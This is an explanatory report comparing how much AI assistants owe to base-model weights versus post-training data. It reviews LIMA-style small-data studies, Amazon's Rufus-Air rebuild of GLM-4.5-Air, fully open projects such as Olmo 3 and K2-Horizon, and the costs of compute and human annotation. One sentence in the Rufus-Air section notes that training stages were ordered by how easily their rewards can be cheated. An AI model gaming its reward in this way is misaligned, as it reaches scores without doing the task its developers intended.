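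P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, doubling the data would multiply the score by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15. The law can only describe a limited range, since it would eventually predict scores above 100%.

To see what the models learned from the extra examples, they had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training sets, which contained 7,500 problems for mathematics and 2,700 questions for the multi-fact task, 900 of which required combining facts.

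They also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's thousand examples and, separately, on a thousand examples for each task. GPT-4o then judged which model's answers were better.

| | LIMA's examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Mathematics, judge's preference | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-fact questions, correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-fact questions, judge's preference | 20% | 57% |

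On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. This is a serious problem for the LIMA paper, which compared LIMA with other assistants only by preference. The judge favoured the more accurate model on the other task, so preferences are not always misleading.

The difference in accuracy probably exaggerates the difference in ability, because the task examples came from the tests' training sets and also taught the expected style of answer. But if formatting stops improving after 100 examples, it can't explain the later gains. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that models improve their reasoning in post-training, or at least learn to apply it better.

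Another experiment used questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ends. It compared two versions of the model trained on these events, one of which had first been trained on multi-fact reasoning. That version correctly answered 55% of the questions that required combining an event with another fact, compared with 37% for the other. Post-training on reasoning had helped the model use facts it learned later, which is hard to describe as a change in answer format.

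### The shortest program that does the task

Defenders and critics of the hypothesis had been using "knowledge" and "capabilities" loosely. In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition that uses neither word. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the score:

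C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

A second quantity, C(T, δ | θ), is the same except that the program may use a model's weights θ, which do not count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. The reduction, C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ), is how much information the weights contain about the task.

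Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, but any working program gives an upper limit on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds. The first contains training examples and trains the model on them before answering, the second contains a small set of additional weights, and the third contains a prompt. They compressed the examples and prompts with the model itself, so text the model could already predict took up little space. LIMA's training examples and URIAL's prompt can therefore be compared by program length.

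The experiments used SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, mostly checkpoints from the end of their first stage of pretraining. On GSM8K, the unaided models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. For English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions such as length limits, the models needed programs of a little over 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores.

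Half a kilobyte cannot contain much mathematics, so most of the mathematics Olmo 3 32B used must already have been in its weights. The result also suggests that a GSM8K score like the 14.7% above may be low partly because the model has not been told how to answer.

The definition also explains why the steady gains from more data that Raghavendra and colleagues found don't refute the hypothesis. The required program length depends on δ, so a short program may reach a good score while a slightly better score needs a much longer one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no length below which adaptation counts as superficial, so their version of the hypothesis is clearer than the old one but harder to disprove.

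Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared pretrained models with post-trained ones. The best program they found for pretrained SmolLM3 reached 58.4% on GSM8K and was about 6 gigabytes long. After the developer's post-training, the model could reach 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved it further. On IFEval, the best score rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. The researchers emphasise that post-training makes good performance much easier to reach. For outsiders, the higher best scores matter at least as much, because the public mathematics data in this experiment did not bring the pretrained model close to the developer's result. However, the developer had included the training data for both tests in post-training, which may explain part of the gain.

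A short program can also take a lot of data and computing to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the final program, so we can infer little from their results about how much data and computing the search required.

### Reinforcement learning after wrong examples

Raghavendra and colleagues improved reasoning through instruction tuning alone. Misra, Vinod and Dai showed in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) that reinforcement learning can produce much of that improvement instead. They deliberately trained a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, on GSM8K problems with errors in the worked solutions. They varied the type of error, its position, the share of corrupted solutions and whether the final answer was also wrong. This gave 361 versions of the dataset, including one without errors.

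After instruction tuning, they applied GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that favours attempts scoring above the average for the same problem. In the scores below, a problem counts as solved if at least one of two attempts is correct.

| Instruction tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean worked solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| Only corrupted solutions (average) | 13.80% | about 60% |
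| Eight three-line examples with wrong sums | not given | 69.30% |
| None | not given | 35.00% |

The eight examples contained only a simple addition in the right layout, with an answer such as 655 + 115 = 26. These examples were a better starting point for reinforcement learning than thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning teaches form and that the model then finds the reasoning through reinforcement learning. They suspect that long training on full solutions makes a model less likely to explore other approaches.

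The 69.30% figure should be read with caution because it is the best result among six sets of wrong examples. Eight correct sums led to only 60.93%, and wrong sums are unlikely to teach the model more than correct ones, so much of the difference is probably chance. The recovery from corrupted solutions is better established, since even the worst of the 360 corrupted versions ended within two points of the clean one. The study covers one small model and one kind of problem, with answers that a program can check.

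Every reinforcement-learning run used the full set of 7,473 GSM8K problems with their correct answers, so the result doesn't show that the model needed little data overall. The model could learn without correct worked solutions because it had thousands of problems and a reliable grader. Good example answers may be harder to replace for tasks without such a grader, which include much of what people ask an assistant.

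### Small datasets can be expensive

Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that the main weakness of their approach was the mental effort of writing varied prompts and detailed answers in a consistent style, which they considered hard to scale up. Their 1,000 examples also relied on years of unpaid work by many people on Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, who wrote, voted on and moderated a larger pool of material.

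Two projects from early 2025 repeated the experiment for difficult mathematics, with similar results. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had a Gemini model write out its reasoning for each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could solve, then chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these. The table gives scores on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students.

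| Training examples | AIME 2024 | GPU hours for training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, carefully selected | 50.0% | 7 |
| 1,000, chosen at random | 36.7% | not given |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 394 |

Selecting examples saved almost all of the training time, and the model solved only one fewer problem out of 30. Muennighoff and colleagues still generated about 59 worked answers for each one they kept. The selected answers did not all have to be right, since the team's own grader judged only 53.6% of them correct. This fits the later findings on corrupted solutions.

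In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected 817 problems from tens of millions. They used several reasoning models to discard problems that were too easy, collected solutions from people and models, and studied the solutions together to decide what makes a good one. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 16.5% on AIME 2024 before training on these 817 examples and 57.1% after. It scored 50.2% when trained instead on a public set of 114,000 examples. The older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat scored only 10.0% after training on the same 817 examples. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to the mathematics and code in the newer one's pretraining.

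Both projects started from a version of Qwen2.5-32B that Alibaba had already turned into an assistant with its own post-training data, not from a base model. The number of examples behind these results is therefore far larger than 817 or 1,000. The small datasets added long reasoning to a model that could already follow instructions and solve many problems.

More than three years after *LIMA*, developers who start from a base model still use far more examples. *IronLLM* (2026), a September report on compact models for robots and other devices, describes instruction tuning on several million conversations. More than a third of these are general questions, whose stated purpose is to expose the model to many response formats and styles, so the developers evidently wanted much more than a thousand examples even for teaching format.

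## Assistants rebuilt from public data

Most of the experiments so far changed one ingredient at a time, on small models. A more direct test is to take a company's published base model, post-train it on public data, and compare the result with the company's own assistant built from the same weights. If the outsiders' version is as good, they matched the company's assistant without its private data.

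### Amazon's rebuild of GLM-4.5-Air

A team at Amazon ran this test on a large model in September 2026 and described it in *Rufus-Air*. The team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in 2025. That model has 106 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token. The team compared its assistant, also called Rufus-Air, with Z.AI's GLM-4.5-Air and with INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect had made from the same base model. The comparison also included Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which is about the same size but has a different base.

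| Test | What it covers | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Instructions a program can check | 95.4 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 91.3 |
| IFBench | Less familiar instructions of that kind | 76.9 | 33.6 | 29.3 | 68.6 |
| Multi-challenge | Long conversations | 65.8 | 36.0 | 36.5 | 50.7 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Difficult open-ended requests | 89.1 | 55.0 | 54.6 | 74.5 |
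| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | Stories and similar requests | 53.0 | 60.3 | 45.4 | 61.5 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 86.7 | 86.5 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 75.6 | 73.9 | 72.4 | 75.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Competitive programming | 76.4 | 59.6 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| Tau2, telecom | Customer service with tools | 93.0 | 32.7 | 40.8 | 72.4 |
| BrowseComp | Facts that are hard to find online | 37.1 | 22.7 | 12.3 | 35.2 |
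| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a command line | 42.7 | 24.7 | 25.8 | 42.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 65.6 | 50.6 | 46.0 | 59.2 |

Rufus-Air beats GLM-4.5-Air on 19 of the 20 benchmarks in the full comparison and loses only on creative writing. Its lead is small on AIME 2026 and GPQA and large on instruction following and tool use, where the team spent most of its effort. INTELLECT-3 trails GLM-4.5-Air on 12 of the 20, so a good base model doesn't guarantee that outsiders will match the developer.

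The tests favoured Rufus-Air somewhat. The team tested agent skills, except search, in the same software environment it had used for training, which was new to the other models. It also tuned one training stage against GPQA, and some tests, such as AIME 2026, did not exist when Z.AI released its assistant.

The customer-service scores depend heavily on which model plays the customer. On the retail version, GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0 with one simulated customer and 80.7 with another. But an earlier checkpoint of Rufus-Air scored higher than GLM-4.5-Air with all three simulated customers the team tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the lead.

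### What each stage added

The first stage was instruction tuning on nine million examples from 17 public datasets. The team used the answers as published and generated no new ones. Mathematics and coding-agent examples made up 19% of the total but, because they are long, supplied 49% of the tokens that counted towards the loss. Three passes over the data took about 13 days on 512 GPUs. Scores on held-out tests levelled off during the first pass, and the team continued from a checkpoint saved during the second.

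Seven stages of reinforcement learning followed, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. The team mostly ordered the stages by how hard their rewards are to cheat, starting with the hardest and ending with the reward model, which is the easiest.

| Stage | Training data | Change on the tests it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 9 million public examples | Compared with GLM-4.5-Air: IFBench +24.2, AIME 2025 +6.6, GPQA −5.7 |
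| Reasoning | About 121,000 mathematics, science and puzzle problems | GPQA 68.2 to 73.5 |
| Programming | 29,405 problems | LiveCodeBench 68.6 to 75.9 |
| Instruction following | About 27,000 generated prompts | IFBench 63.8 to 77.8, Multi-challenge 31.1 to 55.8 |
| General tool use | About 2,000 tasks in simulated services | Tau2 retail 74.0 to 83.8 |
| Coding agent | About 4,000 terminal and software tasks | SWE-bench Verified 65.6 to 67.8 |
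| Search agent | About 2,200 questions | BrowseComp 34.2 to 37.2 |
| Reward model | 75,815 prompts | Hard prompts 83.1 to 89.1, creative writing 38.6 to 53.0 |

The first row compares the tuned model with Z.AI's assistant because the team did not measure the gain over the untuned base model. We therefore can't calculate how much training on the nine million examples improved the model.

The later agent stages account for little of Rufus-Air's lead over GLM-4.5-Air. Before the coding-agent stage, the model already scored 65.6 on SWE-bench Verified, the same as the finished model. Before the search stage, it was already 11.5 points ahead on BrowseComp. The public instruction data probably accounts for much of the lead, since it included 549,222 coding-agent examples and millions of other tool-use conversations. But the team did not run these tests straight after instruction tuning, so the early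 reinforcement-learning stages may also have contributed.

However, on Multi-challenge, which tests long conversations, the model was worse than GLM-4.5-Air until the instruction-following stage added 24.7 points, the largest gain of any stage. The team generated the prompts for that stage itself, so this part of the recipe is only loosely "public data".

Several stages also discarded most of their candidate problems. A model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts get the same reward. For the search stage, the team began with 36,614 questions, removed any the model could answer without searching, and kept those it got right in one, two or three of eight attempts. The number of useful problems in a public collection therefore depends on the model, and more of the problems will be too easy for a stronger model.

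### What the rebuild borrowed

Amazon's team commissioned no new human annotation and had no teacher model of its own, but other developers' models had generated much of the public data. These included DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1, several of Alibaba's Qwen models, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Mistral's Mixtral and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. One dataset derives from ShareGPT, so ChatGPT may have generated some of its text, which raises licensing doubts. Another allows only research use. None of the models named as sources belongs to the GLM family, so Rufus-Air did not reach its scores by copying Z.AI's assistant.

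Other models also helped with reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS checked that problems were solvable, and a large Qwen model wrote instructions and the programs that check them. In generated conversations, a teacher model also played a user who tried to make the assistant fail. A smaller Qwen model graded the search answers. A published reward model took the place of new human rankings.

The base model may already have had some assistant training. It came with a chat format that includes markers for reasoning, which is consistent with Z.AI having trained it on such text but doesn't prove it. Amazon's team treated the base model as fixed and did not investigate. The rebuild relied on open weights for both the base model and the teachers whose answers replaced Z.AI's private data.

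### How much a rebuild can prove

Rufus-Air shows that outsiders did not need Z.AI's private post-training data to match GLM-4.5-Air on these tests. One such success is enough to show that the private data is unnecessary for a given base model and level of performance. A failure would be weaker evidence that the data is needed, because a model such as INTELLECT-3 might trail GLM-4.5-Air due to its data, its training budget or its makers' priorities.

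The two assistants differ in their training methods and probably in the computing power used, as well as in their data, so the result does not show that the public data is better than Z.AI's. Amazon's team also worked about a year later, when better teacher models were available. To compare the datasets alone, someone would have to train the same base model on Z.AI's data with Amazon's methods, and only Z.AI could supply that data.

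The comparison also provides little evidence of how much the base model contributed, because both assistants started from the same one. A group without access to a model like GLM-4.5-Air-Base could have all 17 datasets and still be unable to build Rufus-Air.

### An earlier rebuild and a cheaper one

The Allen Institute for AI did something similar in 2024 with Meta's Llama 3.1. According to *Tülu 3*, a launch post by one of the project's members, the team targeted Meta's own assistants, surpassed them at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and published its data, code and recipe. Until then, open projects had relied mainly on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset of about 60,000 examples. The Tülu 3 team built preference datasets with more than 300,000 prompts, included answers from the model it was training, and introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

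This helps to interpret Feuer and Hegde's results, in which Meta's version of Llama 3.1 8B still scored five points higher than one that outsiders had only instruction-tuned. Tülu 3 added the missing stages and overtook Meta's version on Tülu 3's own set of tests. Outsiders could therefore close the gap that instruction tuning left, although they had to build new preference data to do it.

In *Typhoon-S*, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026) asked how little a national project would need to build an assistant. Base models adapted to Thai often contain a lot of knowledge about Thailand but follow instructions and use tools poorly. For instruction tuning, the researchers combined 200,000 examples from Tülu 3, 100,000 from a public tool-use dataset and 40,000 in Thai. Many of the Thai prompts were translations of WildChat messages, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the answers.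 In early trials, combining Thai requests with English constraints improved results even in mathematics and programming.

They then used on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects the student token by token. In a quarter of the training steps, the student writes the answer itself, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. In the rest, the answer comes from the dataset. If q is the teacher's probability for a token v at a given position and p is the student's, training minimises

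loss = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) log [ q(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ],

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and T is its length. The loss is zero when the two models agree completely. Because the sum covers every token in the vocabulary, the method in practice requires a teacher whose weights the team can run.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, the two stages took about two days on eight GPUs. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai report strong general performance from both a Thai-adapted base model and a general one. These results are good evidence that a small group can make a usable assistant from open data and model weights, but they don't show that it would beat the developer's own version.

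### Projects that publish the whole chain

Rebuilding an assistant on a company's base model still leaves the details of pretraining hidden. Three recent projects trained their own base models and published far more of what went into them.

| Project | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | Published | Published for every stage | Checkpoints, code, training logs |
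| Apertus 1.5 (October 2026) | Listed, with versions and licences | Instruction mixture and preference pairs published | Stage checkpoints, code, the principles used in training |
| K2-Horizon (September 2026) | 21.6 terabytes published | Software for regenerating it | 380 checkpoints, code, training logs |

Olmo 3 shows most clearly where a fully open model still falls behind, because Ettinger and colleagues tested base models and assistants separately. The table compares their 32-billion-parameter model with two of Alibaba's. The assistant scores are for Olmo 3.1 Think, an improved version from December 2025.

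| | Olmo 3 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model: mathematics | 61.9 | 64.7 | not released |
| Base model: programming | 39.7 | 48.3 | not released |
| Base model: science questions | 74.5 | 82.2 | not released |
| Assistant: AIME 2025 | 78.1 | 13.4 | 70.9 |
| Assistant: IFBench | 68.1 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| Assistant: LiveCodeBench v3 | 83.3 | 49.9 | 90.2 |
| Assistant: MMLU | 86.4 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
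| Assistant: GPQA | 57.5 | 44.6 | 67.3 |

The Olmo base model scores lower than Qwen 2.5's in four of five groups of tests, but the Olmo assistant scores far higher than Qwen 2.5's on most tasks. Newer post-training more than made up for the somewhat weaker base model. Compared with Qwen 3, the Olmo assistant scores higher on seven of 16 tests and lower on nine, with some of its larger gaps in science, logic puzzles and programming.

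Alibaba has not published the base model for Qwen 3 32B, so nobody outside the company can say how much of that gap comes from post-training. It did publish the 8-billion-parameter base model, which scores 67.2 in mathematics, 46.1 in programming and 78.8 on science questions before any post-training by outsiders. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scores 54.7, 30.7 and 66.4, so at this size a large gap exists before post-training begins. One cause may be that Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen 3.

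Computing power limited Olmo 3 too. After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues continued the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, using the same set of problems. Its scores rose by more than 5 points on AIME and more than 20 on IFBench. The original run of about five days had been too short to make full use of the public data.

### Apertus 1.5

Xu and colleagues accepted tighter limits on their data, training only on openly available material, removing pages from older web collections if the sites' owners had since opted out, and excluding material under restrictive licences. Their 8-billion-parameter assistant follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight ones, and leads fully open models of its class on tests of knowledge. But they say that fully open models in general trail open-weight ones.

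They don't attribute that gap to a single cause. The base model was at least part of the problem for the first version of Apertus. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 39.7 in mathematics and 23.3 in programming before post-training, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 62.0 and 36.3. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues pretrained the base models on another two to four trillion tokens and replaced the post-training, so the improvement over version 1.0 reflects both changes. Others can examine the two changes separately using the published stage checkpoints.

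### K2-Horizon

The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released six K2-Horizon models on 3 September 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). The next day, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, tested the links and found that the weights were available but the two training datasets were not. According to the largest model's page, its data and code would be released later.

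By November, the institute had published the 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data, along with a technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026). For midtraining and post-training, it released the software that generated the data and suggested that others regenerate it. The software is less useful than the data because the team generated its instruction data mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Anyone repeating the process would have to run those models at great length and would get different examples. The team also bought some reinforcement-learning problems from commercial suppliers, which no software can regenerate.

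The largest model has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token. The table compares it with MiniMax M3, which is close in size, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which is twice as large.

| Test | K2-Horizon | MiniMax M3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified (tool use) | 65.3 | 53.7 | 59.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 65.2 | 77.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 42.6 | 43.8 | 46.7 |
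| GPQA | 87.3 | 92.9 | 89.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 39.0 | 41.1 |

K2-Horizon competes well on agent tasks but falls behind on expert science, much as Olmo 3 did against Qwen 3. A smaller K2-Horizon model with 36 billion parameters also beats Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.6 35B on Terminal-Bench (58.6 to 44.9) but loses on GPQA (80.8 to 84.1). The K2 team identifies expert science as its main weakness but has not tested whether the base model, the data or the amount of computing is responsible. The table also shows Z.AI's progress since GLM-4.5-Air. GLM-5.2 scores well above Rufus-Air's 42.7 on Terminal-Bench, although the test conditions differ and GLM-5.2 has seven times as many parameters.

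The K2 team's tests of its largest model at several points show how much of an assistant's ability a base model may already have.

| Test | After midtraining | After reinforcement learning | After final instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 59.2 | 68.1 | 72.8 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 11.0 | 19.5 | 34.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 37.8 | 46.1 | 70.2 |

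The model could already answer most BrowseComp questions before post-training, because the team had included records of agents at work in midtraining. An outsider who rebuilt the assistant by training this checkpoint on public data would start with that ability, and might mistakenly attribute it to the public data. The same could be true of GLM-4.5-Air-Base.

On the other three tests, the final instruction tuning raised scores more than reinforcement learning had. Some of that gain may come from learning the formats that agent software uses, which was one purpose of the stage. The stage was also large, at 330 billion tokens, compared with the 27 billion that counted towards the loss in each pass over Rufus-Air's data. Its examples came largely from two other companies' open-weight models, so this model's scores also depend on those models.

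### Repeating a recipe

None of these projects reports that an outside group has rerun its whole recipe and obtained the same scores, but outsiders have reused parts. Typhoon-S uses Tülu 3's instruction data, and Djuhera and colleagues trained two base models on it. Rufus-Air includes 3,109 programming problems from Olmo 3's post-training data and a dataset from K2-Horizon's predecessor. The K2 team used instruction-following prompts from the Allen Institute and Nvidia. This reuse shows that the data is useful beyond the model it was made for, but it doesn't verify the original results.

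Rufus-Air would be difficult to rebuild exactly, even with all the public datasets. The first stage alone ran on 512 GPUs, and the team trained its search agent with an internal Amazon search service. Some scores would also be hard to reproduce because the search tests use live web pages, and the team considers results comparable only if they come from the same period.

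## What data and weights cost, and who supplies them

Amazon's team built Rufus-Air from a base model that Z.AI had already paid for and public datasets that were free to download. The team did not pay for any new human answers. Whether weights or data are scarcer depends partly on what each would cost to replace and partly on whether anyone will keep giving them away.

### The supply of strong models

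On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, were closed and the next four were open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which reproduces the ranking, puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader. Three more large open-weight models have appeared since: Beam from Reflection AI, an American start-up, in October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Amazon's Ergo on 1 December. An outsider can therefore choose among at least half a dozen strong open models. Hugging Face hosts over three million public models, according to the news digest AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, though most are presumably small or adapted from others.

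*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common scale. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, and 177 days for Ergo, the best American one. At release, it was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so the lag shows no clear trend since 2024.

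Other estimates are similar. Mozilla calculates a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Hugging Face puts it at two to five months. Barry reports a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka points out that the true lag could be longer, because companies may reach a score with private models before they release one. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks to measure several years of progress, because each benchmark is tied to a particular era. They still judge Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

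Open weights come from a few companies, most of them Chinese. In August, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, but a company can withhold its next model, and governments can intervene. Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

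### What it costs to train one

Intelligibberish (2026), a blog on AI news, reports that Arcee, a 30-person San Francisco company, spent $20 million training a 400-billion-parameter reasoning model, which it then gave away. The blog is a weak source, but known computing times suggest a cost of the same order of magnitude. Reflection AI trained the 500-billion-parameter Beam for two months on several thousand GPUs, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*. If "several thousand" means 4,000 and a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, the training cost about $11.5 million.

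Smaller models cost much less. Training the base model for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 47 days on 1,024 GPUs, or 1.16 million GPU-hours. At the same assumed price, that costs $2.3 million, and the nine days of post-training add about $440,000. These sums leave out salaries, failed runs and preliminary experiments, so they are closer to the cost of repeating a training run than of developing a model.

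An outsider who downloads the weights avoids all of this. The base model is therefore the easiest part of a typical rebuild to get, even though it would be the most expensive to replace.

### What comes with the weights

Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI requires. (Next to this count, Mozilla lists the ten points of the organisation's older definition for software, which does not mention training data.) The count covers only prominent releases. Olmo 3 and Apertus come with their data, and Mozilla's own introduction praises a Swiss public model, evidently Apertus, for publishing weights, data and training code.

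Licences are less of an obstacle. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative, notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence the Initiative approves for software, but adds that this does not make them open-source AI.

Developers who disclose only part of how they trained a model publish very different things under similar names. Nvidia's Nemotron releases include much of the training data. Reflection AI's "training recipes" for Beam are code templates for fine-tuning the model, with tools for checking whether fine-tuning has damaged its abilities or safeguards. They help customers customise Beam but do not describe what Reflection AI trained it on.

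Thinking Machines Lab, another American start-up, describes its training data too generally for anyone to rebuild it. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company lists the sources for its open-weight model Inkling as including content from the open internet, public repositories and "certain datasets" from third parties. Even a much fuller description might not be enough. A participant in the forum discussion *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* doubted that anyone could recreate an equivalent system without the data itself, and suggested that an organisation try it to show that the definition's promise is real.

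### What OpenAssistant's labour would have cost

OpenAssistant's volunteers completed about 625,000 tasks for the first release. If a task took three minutes on average, they worked 31,250 hours, which would have cost $468,750 at $15 an hour. Nobody recorded the times, but three minutes is plausible. A nine-message conversation tree took about nine writing tasks and 36 judging tasks, so if each writing task took ten minutes and each judging task took one, the average would be 2.8 minutes.

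The result depends heavily on both assumptions. The lowest wage in the table, $3.85, is the median minimum wage across 167 countries, which Kandpal and Raffel (2025) use for their estimates in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. The highest, $45, is the starting rate in an advertisement for copywriters that led one applicant to an AI data company, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on AI data workers.

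| Average time per task | $3.85 an hour | $15 an hour | $45 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $40,000 | $156,000 | $469,000 |
| 3 minutes | $120,000 | $469,000 | $1.4 million |
| 10 minutes | $401,000 | $1.6 million | $4.7 million |

Specialists would cost far more. Recruiters now advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, the three-minute estimate would rise to $12.5 million, though few of OpenAssistant's questions required legal expertise.

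The middle estimate is about $43 per complete tree, or $6.70 per assistant message. The total is close to the estimated computing cost of Olmo 3's post-training and about a fifth of the cost of its base model. A company or foundation could pay that much, so ordinary human conversations are expensive for a university group but not scarce in the way a frontier base model would be if nobody gave one away. The estimate excludes servers, software and the moderators' time.

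Generating answers with a model costs almost nothing by comparison. GLM-5.2's output costs $4.40 per million tokens, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Replacing all 69,614 assistant messages in OpenAssistant's first release with GLM-5.2's answers would cost about $150, assuming 500 tokens per answer. Generating the 27 billion tokens that counted towards the loss in Rufus-Air's instruction data would cost about $119,000 at the same price, excluding the charge for reading the prompts. The supply of cheap instruction data therefore depends largely on the supply of open weights.

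### Pricing text by the word

Kandpal and Raffel reach a very different conclusion about the cost of data, because they ask what it would cost to pay people for all the text that a model trains on. They estimated this for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, assuming that people write 30 words a minute without pausing to think. At $3.85 an hour, the price of a word is

$3.85 / (30 × 60) ≈ $0.0021,

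or about a fifth of a cent. The resulting data costs are generally 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the model. For GPT-4 the ratio is 300, and for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train, it is 6,000.

They deliberately chose low figures. Their method puts the cost of writing the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but the publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition, not counting printing. Even with these low figures, writing the training text would cost more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten model developers they examined, and more than the entire annual revenue of three.

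Nearly all of this text is pretraining data, which developers collect from the web for little or nothing. The estimate supports Kandpal and Raffel's argument about what developers owe writers, but it is little help in judging what outsiders lack, because they can download much of the same text. If courts or lawmakers required payment for the text, almost no open project could afford pretraining, and existing open weights would become much more valuable.

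Pricing by the word also works badly for post-training data, because it ignores the expertise and checking that make an example expensive. The answers in LIMA's thousand examples contain roughly half a million words, so they would cost about $1,100 by this method.

### Human data compared with computing

Developers pay a lot per item for some post-training data. Katya, the pseudonymous applicant in the Chinese feature, joined a project run by Mercor, an American company that hires professionals to produce training data. She and several hundred others wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took several hours. A three-hour task at $45 an hour would cost $135 in wages. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*), so the customer would pay roughly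 $200 for that task.

Prices in China are comparable. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on Chinese data companies, gives a price of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or about $150 to $440, for a record of someone using a piece of software. Ten thousand of these records would cost between $1.5 million and $4.4 million. A record of a complete piece of office work can sell for 10,000 yuan. One founder with a profitable app told the reporters that a friend at DeepSeek had advised him to stop making products and sell his data.

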